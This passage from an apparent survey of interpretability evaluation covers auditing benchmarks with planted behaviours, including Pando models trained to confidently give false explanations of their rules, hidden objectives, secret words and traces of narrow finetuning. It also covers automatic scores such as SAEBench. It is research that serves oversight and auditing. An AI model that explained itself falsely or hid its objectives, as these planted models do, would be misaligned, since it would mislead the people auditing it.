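Some planted behaviours are easy to find in conversation. For example, a model that flatters everyone will also flatter the investigator. An agent that finds such a behaviour with an SAE might have found it just as easily without one, so AuditBench includes a condition with chat alone. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and controls how much an investigator can learn by asking the model to explain itself.

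They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Each question gives values for ten named fields, such as colour, brand and year. The right answer comes from a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A made-up example of a two-field rule is "If the car is red, say yes only if it was made after 2015. If it is blue, say yes only if it was made before 2010." The depth of a tree is the number of fields it uses, and a tree of depth *d* has 2<sup>*d*</sup> endpoints.

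The models fall into three groups:

- **Truthful:** the model explains its answer with the rule it really follows.
- **No explanation:** the model's training included only questions and answers, so anything it says about its reasons is mostly empty or made up.
- **False:** the model confidently gives a different rule, which shares no fields with the real one.

Pando is a simulation test in which the researchers know the rule behind each model's answers. For each model, the investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers, and sometimes also the output of one tool for those cases. It then wrote down a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 new cases. The score is the percentage of these cases in which GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the model's answer.

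The comparison with plain questioning has a mathematical basis. Let *D* be the ten cases with their answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let Acc\* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

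*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the other three. If a model has truthfully stated its whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. But the bound allows a gain as large as 10 points once *I* reaches 2 × 0.1², or 0.02 nats, which is about 3% of the information in a fair coin toss. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing when a tool cannot help.

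The table shows average accuracy across all four depths, in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points. Comparisons between methods should be somewhat more precise, because every method was tested on the same models and cases.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
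| Gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a modified gradient) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a program votes over possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them helped more than any tool. Asking added 8.8 points, compared with 6.4 for relevance patching, and a study that tested only the tools would have missed this. When models gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Investigators who saw false explanations did slightly worse than those who saw only the ten answers, and they named the irrelevant fields more often than chance would predict.

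The gain from gradients is less impressive than it looks, because the program in the last row of the table did about as well as the plain gradient without using a language model or activations. The program generates decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. In the group with false explanations, it nearly matched relevance patching. It has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees and the rule is one, but its score also shows that GPT-5.1 did not get everything it could out of the ten answers. The mathematical bound is for an ideal predictor, but a real predictor can also gain from a tool that only makes existing information easier to use.

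However, the gradients did provide some information about the rule. Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the investigator identified its fields, using the F1 score. Without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the voting program. Accuracy rose less because an investigator also needs the thresholds and the answer at each endpoint. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and ten random cases reach about 7.6 of them on average if all are equally likely. Someone who knew all the fields and thresholds but had to guess the answers at the endpoints those cases missed would be right about 74% of the time, while no method got above 61% at this depth.

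Zhong and colleagues calculated an importance score for each field from each tool's output. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only about 2% or less of the variation in the SAE scores. The SAEs failed partly because latents about colour, for example, show that the model has registered the car's colour, which it does whether or not colour affects the decision. The SAEs were also existing ones made for Gemma 2, so they may have had no latents for a rule that the model learned later.

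Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, but the best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching. None of the successful changes used a new source of information from inside the model.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

CHIVE, the system that found Gemma's mistake with `randomNum`, makes it possible to run a similar test on natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to find odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and look for their causes by editing prompts:

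1. Collect 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model flag unexpected behaviours and write a yes-or-no question that detects each one in a single response.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt to test possible causes. Collect 30 new responses after each edit and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
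4. Have a judge check that the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

Each edit can become a test item, which describes the edit and claims that it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 points or less, and they leave out anything in between. The table applies this rule to some of the edits for `randomNum`.

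| Edit | Responses with the wrong range | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) | | |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 1 of 30 (3%) | 83 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | Left out |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | 30 | Left out |
| Add a comment that explains what `max` and `min` do | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | False |

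There is a gap between 15 and 50 because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 13 points. An edit with no effect is therefore very unlikely to produce a measured change of 50 points. A real change of 30 points could sometimes be measured as 15, so a few of the "false" labels are probably wrong. To reduce these errors, Karvonen and colleagues repeated each edit and kept the roughly 90% of claims that gave the same result.

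The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was a possible cause that the agent chose to test. For example, an explanatory comment barely helped, though many programmers would expect it to fix the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave a predictor the conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, the predictor could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. They chose these tools because all three had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

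| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or the amount of output per call made no real difference, and neither did having an AI agent try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

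With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus, the predictor, changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four fifths of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". The changes lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

For SAEs, the contrast between planted and natural behaviours is weaker than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They cite AuditBench among the successes, but SAEs gave little benefit overall in AuditBench and none in Pando. The contrast is clearer for activation oracles, which beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 planted behaviours in AuditBench but gave no benefit on natural ones.

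### Traces left by narrow training

One likely reason for the difference is that training a model on a single topic leaves marks that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these marks with a simple comparison of a model's activations before and after the extra training. They ran both versions of the model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into the nearest words, and added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

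For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced something like a cake recipe. The texts used to compute the average had nothing to do with baking, so the model was in effect representing cakes regardless of its input.

Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent investigating 33 models with planted behaviours. With only five questions to each model, the agent identified the general topic or purpose of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The information helped less with details. The agent that had it got a high grade for its full description of the behaviour 30% of the time, compared with 1% for the other agent.

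They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict the texts better by always expecting cakes. To test this, they replaced the trained model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. Predictions of the training texts got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them. Training on varied chat data, which is how companies usually turn a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no trace.

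This fits what happened with CHIVE. If a model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt, and that concept will often be the secret. The same strategy is useless for `randomNum`, because the cause is in the prompt. A description of Gemma's activations that mentions `max`, `min` and a range gives the predictor no information beyond what is already in the code.

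The predictor needs evidence of whether the names caused the mistake, and the tools hardly ever provided it. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by just 0.001.

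### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If traces depend on training, a tool's score should change when researchers plant the same behaviour differently. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained small models from the OLMo and Gemma families with seven methods:

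- two methods used documents about the behaviour, one with and one without an equal amount of unrelated text;
- two used example conversations, again with and without unrelated data;
- two used pairs of better and worse answers, with and without unrelated data;
- the last blended such pairs into the data from one stage of the model's original training.

A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely. Blending the behaviour into the original training data, the most realistic of the seven methods, generally produced some of the hardest models to read. The ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the model family.

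Copying a behaviour from one model to another had an even larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model from the other family on answers from a model with a planted behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the copies, although both showed it about equally often. The copies learned from the first model's ordinary style of writing, so they may not have picked up whatever was unusual about the original training data.

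Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated data to remove the traces. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons with activation oracles, however, mixing made the behaviour harder to find twice, easier twice, and made little difference four times. One possible explanation is that mixing sometimes weakens the behaviour itself, as in one of Minder and colleagues' models, where belief in the false facts fell along with the traces. Szablewski and colleagues ruled this out by matching how often the models showed the behaviour.

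The models in this study have only about a billion parameters, and its three behaviours are much simpler than a hidden objective. But the result still shows that a tool's score on a single planted model partly measures how someone trained that model. The tools also did best when they could compare the model with its original version, and many real models have no natural version without the behaviour.

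### Planted hints

A researcher can also plant the cause in the prompt instead of the model. For example, they can add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a test question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. This is a popular way to test models' explanations of their own answers because researchers can remove the hint to check whether it affected the answer.

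Hase and Potts (2026) used this set-up to study a way of training models to reason more faithfully. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. A hint is one obvious cause with one expected effect, so a model can do well by learning to look for hints, without getting better at recognising what influenced its answer in other cases.

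Carry-over was better in the opposite direction. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's edits to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although neither had been trained on hints. Training on many different natural causes seems to have helped them predict the effect of a single planted one.

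### How much the failure on natural behaviours shows

Karvonen and colleagues point out three limits to their result. The first is that the tools could only read activations. This restriction was necessary because an investigator who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome, and changing activations comes close to doing the same. But the restriction also excludes many of the strongest methods in the field, including the kind of swap that changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment.

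The study also left out gradients, which is a pity because they were the only internal signal that reliably helped in Pando. A gradient estimates how a small change to the input would affect the output, which is close to the question in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues might reasonably count using gradients as running an approximate version of the experiment. Until someone tests them, the result covers three tools that describe activations, not interpretability tools in general.

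Second, nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them. If 0.82 were the limit, even a perfect tool would show no uplift over the conversation alone. There is some evidence of at least a little room for improvement. On the full set of claims, before quality filters, the two models trained on CHIVE's results scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. However, these claims were about Qwen models, and on the filtered set the trained models did no better than Opus.

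Third, the test only covers causes that people can find by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools are more valuable when prompt edits can't reveal the cause. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never said so. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones.

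That is plausible, but a tool has to connect a cause to a behaviour to predict the effect of an edit, whereas it may only have to identify an active concept that nothing in the conversation mentions to detect a suspicion. The tools did this well with secret words. A tool could therefore fail with CHIVE and still be good at detecting unspoken suspicions, though it would not show whether a suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

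### What failure and success on planted behaviours predict

Zhong and colleagues make the same lower-bound argument for Pando that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make for artificial activations. They note that most tools struggle even in Pando's simplified setting, which has short rules and named fields.

However, Pando is harder than many real investigations in at least two ways. Its investigators cannot choose which cases to see, whereas someone investigating a real model can follow up on a suspicion. Its rules are also arbitrary. A real model's bias about car colours would probably have come from its original training data, along with other things it learned about colours, and an SAE trained on that model might have a latent for it. Nobody has shown that this would make the SAE more useful, but the lower-bound argument depends on the assumption that it wouldn't.

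A method that fails on one set of planted behaviours may still work on another. SAEs gave no reliable gain in Pando, but an SAE helped the agent find the scepticism about AI regulation in AuditBench, and human teams used one successfully in the original auditing game. Failures on several different tasks are better evidence that a method won't help much. SAEs gave little or no overall benefit in AuditBench, Pando and CHIVE, and Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they gave so little signal. SAE labels will therefore probably be of little help to an AI investigator.

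Success on planted behaviours is a weaker guide because a method can succeed by detecting traces of narrow training that natural behaviours may not leave. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of working on natural behaviours, and consider three possible tests on planted ones.

| Type of planted test | A working tool passes | A useless tool passes | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a fail |
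|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with strong traces | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Strong traces, but hard in ways real cases are not | 65% | 60% | 32% | 27% |
| Few traces | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

In the first test, only failure is informative, as Zhong and colleagues would expect. In the second, neither result is very informative, because even a working tool often fails. The third removes the shortcut so that success becomes informative, which is what Szablewski and colleagues' blended and copied models are meant to do.

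The kind of question may matter more than whether someone planted the behaviour. Finding a secret word means noticing something that does not belong in the prompt. In Pando and CHIVE, the task is to identify which things already in the prompt affected the answer, and tools that describe activations did not reliably help in either. In this respect, Pando's planted rules were a better guide to natural behaviours than the secret words. Two benchmarks are not enough to establish the pattern, but trying Pando's successful gradient methods on CHIVE's claims would test it directly.

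## Checking automatic scores against people and against known answers

Studies with people are slow, and toy environments leave out much of what real models do, so an evaluator with thousands of explanations to judge will usually want an automatic score. Before relying on one, they should check that it agrees with a standard they trust more.

### How to check a score

The check has four steps:

1. Choose the standard. It should measure whatever the score is meant to stand in for: ratings for plausibility, people's performance on a task for usefulness, or a known answer for faithfulness.
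2. Apply the score and the standard to the same explanations. These should range from very good to very bad, and raters should not see the scores.
3. Compare the results at the level of the decision, which may be about single explanations or whole methods.
4. Estimate the noise in both measurements and allow for it.

A good automatic score can look bad when it is checked against the wrong standard. A test of faithfulness should rank a real attribution above a heat map that ignores the classifier, but people in Nguyen and colleagues' study made about equally good decisions with either. Someone who used those decisions as the standard might reject the test even if it measured faithfulness correctly.

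The level at which a score is checked matters because the score can work for comparing methods but fail for judging single explanations. A score that correlates only weakly with ratings of single explanations may still rank methods well, since averaging over 500 explanations per method removes most of the noise. If people like short explanations, a score that rewards brevity will separate a terse method from a wordy one, but it may be useless for finding the bad explanations within either method.

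When the decision is about methods, the sample size is the number of methods. Colin and colleagues had six methods per scenario when they checked the Deletion score against people's predictions, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Scoring more explanations makes each method's average more precise but does not change this threshold.

### The noise ceiling

Random errors in either measurement lower the correlation between them. The size of this effect depends on their reliability, which is the correlation we would expect if we repeated the same measurement on the same explanations. If the errors are independent,

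observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*<sub>people</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub>)

where each *R* is a reliability. Suppose the average ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the automatic score 0.9. The square root of 0.45 is 0.67, so even a perfect score could not be expected to correlate with the ratings at more than about 0.67. This limit is the noise ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.4 then corresponds to a true one of 0.4 / 0.67, or about 0.6.

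To estimate the reliability of the ratings, a researcher can split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. Each half has fewer raters than the full group, so the result needs a correction. If *R* is the reliability of one group, the average of *k* such groups has a reliability of

*R*<sub>k</sub> = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

If ratings from the two halves of the group correlate at 0.33, the full group has a reliability of 0.5. Recruiting four times as many raters would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.85. To estimate the automatic score's reliability, the researcher can run it again with new random choices, such as different test texts.

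The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the 0.4 came from 60 explanations, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.16 to 0.59. Dividing by 0.67 widens that to 0.24 to 0.88, without counting the uncertainty in the reliabilities. The correction is also too generous for someone who plans to use the score, because the score will still be noisy when they use it. They should correct only for the noise in the ratings, which gives 0.4 / √0.5, or 0.57.

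### Weak agreement about general quality

Early comparisons were discouraging. In 2021, Biessmann and Refiano measured how quickly and accurately people labelled images with different explanations, and found that these results did not correlate with automatic quality metrics (*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans In the Loop Are Not Correlated*). *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes another 2021 study, in which Lu and colleagues showed people only the parts of an image that an attribution method had selected. Some methods helped people recognise the images more than others, but automatic faithfulness scores did not match these differences.

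Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on counterfactual explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the model's output, for example "if this mushroom did not smell fishy, the model would call it edible". The researchers selected 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and 167 people answered five questions about them, such as whether an explanation was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of answers, which the researchers averaged into a single quality score.

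They compared this with seven automatic scores, including the number of features changed, the size of the changes, and how unrelated the changed features were to each other. Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality, at 0.31 (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.49). This score is higher when the changed input lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of other classes. The correlations for the other six scores were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

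Some larger correlations in individual datasets cancel out in these averages. For mushrooms, the scores for the number, size and variety of changes correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, variety correlated positively with several ratings. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. A researcher who had validated the variety score on the mushroom data would have used it in the wrong direction on the obesity data.

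Combining the scores did not solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and on average every kind did worse than predicting the mean rating each time. In the example they report in detail, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 results from only 25 explanations.

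Noise in the ratings may explain part of the weak correlations. Liedeker and colleagues describe the reliability of the average ratings as modest but give no figure. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale, so most of the explanations were of similar quality. If we assume that individual answers to the same explanation had a standard deviation of 0.7, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.14, and their reliability would be about 0.57. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation for the trust score from 0.31 to 0.41, which is still too low for the score to replace the raters.

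Two details of the study make even this result hard to interpret. One of the five questions asked whether the model's *prediction* was accurate, which is not a property of the explanation. The answers also ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the paper does not mention reversing the scale before the analysis. If nobody reversed it, explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings, though the size of the correlations would be the same either way.

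### Strong agreement about when a latent is active

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found much better agreement with a test called intruder detection. A person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the same latent, and has to pick out the intruder that does not. The test highlights the tokens that activate the latent, along with some random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the latent stands for something recognisable, the task should be easy, even if nobody can put the concept into words.

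The researchers did the test themselves for 56 latents from a small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time. Their accuracy on each latent had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's (95% confidence interval about 0.74 to 0.90). The correlation probably could not have been much higher, because the human scores came from only 10 to 20 trials per latent. With 15 trials, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

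On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated about as well with one person's (0.86) but less well with the other's (0.69).

As a judge, Gemini Flash 2.0 did about as well as Claude, with a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.64. Paulo and Belrose also tried an alternative that takes little compute, in which a tiny model measures whether the texts that activate a latent resemble one another. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.48. They suspect that it gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

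Although the scores were highly correlated, people usually found the latents more interpretable than the language models did. Claude's ranking of latents is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a claim such as "40% of latents are uninterpretable" would depend on who did the test.

Intruder detection tests latents rather than descriptions of them, but *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) checked an LLM judge on descriptions. The paper explained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Each description stated which tokens the router sends to one expert. The judge read a text with some tokens highlighted and decided whether any of them matched the description.

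Two people and the judge each labelled 150 texts. The people agreed with each other on 81% of the texts, for a kappa of 0.49, and with the judge on 86%, for a kappa of 0.60. The uncertainty in each kappa was about 0.15, so the people did not clearly agree more with the judge than with each other. But there is no sign that replacing one of the people with the judge would have made the labels less consistent.

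In *C2R*, a paper about a new way to train SAEs, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people repeat the whole process behind a description score. For each of 30 latents, three people each looked at texts that activated the latent, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. GPT-5-mini made the same prediction as the people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between its scores for the latents and theirs averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

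Both figures can be right because the scores varied little. With 15 predictions per latent, a 97.3% match leaves an average of 0.4 disagreements per latent. If most latents score above 0.9, that small difference is enough to change their order. GPT-5-mini is probably good enough for estimating an SAE's average score, but if it is used to find the ten worst latents, some of its choices will likely differ from people's.

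### Why the results differ

The studies asked people different questions, such as whether a text activates a latent or how satisfying an explanation is. The first has a correct answer, and people and language models who look for it carefully will often reach the same one. How satisfying an explanation is depends on the person, with no correct answer, since one may want it to be short and another may want more detail.

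The studies of latents also gave people and the judge the same task. Liedeker and colleagues compared people's opinions with properties such as the number of changed features, and had little reason to expect the two to match. Paulo and Belrose found a higher correlation than earlier work on SAEs, but they note that people in that work had not done exactly the same task as the language model.

Part of the difference may come from the range of quality. A third of Paulo and Belrose's latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Explanations this varied are much easier to rank consistently than 85 that people consider about equally good.

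People and an automatic judge can disagree even on a shared task with a correct answer. Müller and colleagues had people and an image classifier identify images from small visible segments. When attribution methods had chosen the segments, people and the classifier largely agreed on which were easy. Segments from Grad-CAM worked well for landscapes and indoor scenes but poorly for objects, while those from XRAI, another attribution method, showed the opposite pattern. When people had chosen the segments, by looking at parts of the image or marking them, human and classifier performance diverged. A researcher who validates an automatic judge on one source of explanations should therefore check it again before using it on another.

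Changing the test can also change the score. Lasy and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Herbst and colleagues, who had reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. In Lasy and colleagues' test, the earlier method's F1 averaged 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on another. Herbst and colleagues had used a more lenient judge and texts with the strongest activations, half of which were positive examples. A judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. If people agree with one version of a score, that is therefore weak evidence for another version with the same name.

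### Training a score to imitate raters

If ratings and automatic scores disagree, a researcher can train a new score to predict the ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues did this for explanations of image classifiers. They collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. Each explanation received five ratings on each of six questions, including whether it was easy to understand and whether it matched how the rater would explain the predicted class.

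Kazmierczak and colleagues' score, PASTA, uses a model trained on images and text to turn an explanation into a list of numbers. For a heat map, the model's input is the image with the map on top. For an explanation made of concepts, it is a sentence that lists them. A small network then uses these numbers and the predicted class to predict the most common of the five ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and explanation methods left out of the training data. It was best at predicting whether an explanation matched the rater's own and whether people could trust it. They suggest that raters agreed more on these questions and gave more varied answers, which made the ratings easier to learn.

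PASTA can compare heat maps with lists of concepts, which few other scores can do, and it takes almost no compute to run. But it cannot measure faithfulness, because it has no access to the classifier's workings. Suppose two classifiers label a photograph "dog", one because of the ears and the other because of the grass. If both come with a heat map that highlights the ears, PASTA gives both explanations the same score, even though the second is false.

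Kazmierczak and colleagues recognise this and recommend plotting the score against a separate measure of faithfulness. One of their own applications needs such a check. For each image, they generate explanations with several methods and keep the one with the highest PASTA score. On its own, this selects the explanation people would find most convincing, whether or not it is true. It would be safer to discard explanations that fail a faithfulness test first, then use PASTA to choose among the rest.

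### Auditing SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked the scores in SAEBench without human raters. He first tested how much each score varied between runs, because a score that measures a property of an SAE should give nearly the same result when it is run again on the same SAE. He ran each score five times with different random choices on one widely used SAE.

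Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The test switches off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the accuracy of the others. In both tests, the researcher must choose how many latents to switch off.

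The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is significant at the 5% level. With five runs, this is about 3.93 (2.78 × √2) times the standard deviation.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
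| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Probing, the least noisy of these, tests whether a classifier can recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from a few latents. For TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for one run of each to be enough to tell them apart.

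These thresholds help in interpreting other papers' results. Jin and colleagues report average description scores between 0.912 and 0.924 for four of their five SAE designs. Chanin measured the noise on a different SAE, but if it was similar here, single runs could not reliably tell any of the four apart. Jin and colleagues confirmed the order with a second judge, GPT-5, which makes it less likely that the order depends on the judge, but it could still depend on which latents were sampled.

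Chanin next tracked the scores during training. A partly trained SAE should usually be worse than a finished one, so a good score should rise. But SCR and TPP with 500 latents both fell. Even at the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs tested. A falling score doesn't prove that the test is bad, since longer training could improve an SAE in most respects and harm it in one. To find out which explanation was right, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could measure directly.

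### Scores against the true features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He built versions of probing, SCR and TPP for these activations and checked whether SAEs with better scores had also recovered the features better. The table shows each score's rank correlation with two measures of recovery: how well the latents' directions match the features' directions, and how well the latents' activity matches the features' activity (F1).

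| Score | Correlation with directions | Correlation with activity |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 latents, SCR was higher for the worse SAEs on both measures, so an engineer who tuned an SAE to raise SCR would probably have moved it away from the true features. Chanin also found two problems with 10 latents, where SCR looks reasonable. First, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE he built directly from the true features. Second, SCR's correlation with directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he varied the artificial activations.

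The SAEs had room for only about a quarter of the features, so Chanin also ran TPP on rare features they had probably not learned, as a negative control. A measure of quality should correlate only weakly with the match in directions on these features, but TPP correlated better on them than on the features the SAEs could have learned. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. Jin and colleagues cite improvements on both as evidence for their training method, but that evidence is now weak.

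Probing did best but could not distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the match in directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin could not check description scores in this way because the artificial features are directions in space, with no text or names to describe. The same applies to RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents alters one fact in a language model's output and leaves related facts alone. The evidence for description scores therefore comes mainly from agreement with people, and Heap and colleagues' results for random networks show that high scores need not reflect anything the model learned.

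A researcher could fill part of this gap by writing a program that acts as a latent on real text. They could make it active only on the word "Paris", for example, and give the judge the descriptions "the word Paris", "cities" and "French words". A good scoring method would give the first description the highest score. This would test the judge and the choice of texts, but not whether real latents follow such simple rules.

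### Large and small differences

Most researchers who use SAEBench want to know whether a small change to an SAE made it better, which is harder than telling good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin compared the scores on two groups of four SAEs trained on a real language model. One group mixed two designs and two levels of sparsity. The other group were all Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels.

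The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the very different SAEs, so the scores broadly agreed on which SAEs were better. It was 0.08 for the similar SAEs, which is hardly any agreement. Two versions of the same probing test, one with a single latent and one with ten, even had a correlation of −0.4.

These figures are rough because each ranking has only four SAEs. The similar SAEs may also have been about equally good, with no true order to find. Either way, a researcher who tests four similar SAEs once and names the best one is probably reporting noise. Chanin trained each of the similar SAEs three times with different random starting points. For several scores, including SCR at its standard setting, a different SAE scored best in each round of training.

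### When people and the judge make the same mistake

Agreement with people shows that an LLM judge can stand in for them, but a judge that always agrees with people will also repeat their mistakes. For example, many programmers would call Gemma's mistake with `randomNum` an addition error. That is probably wrong, but a language model trained on a lot of code may well give the same answer.

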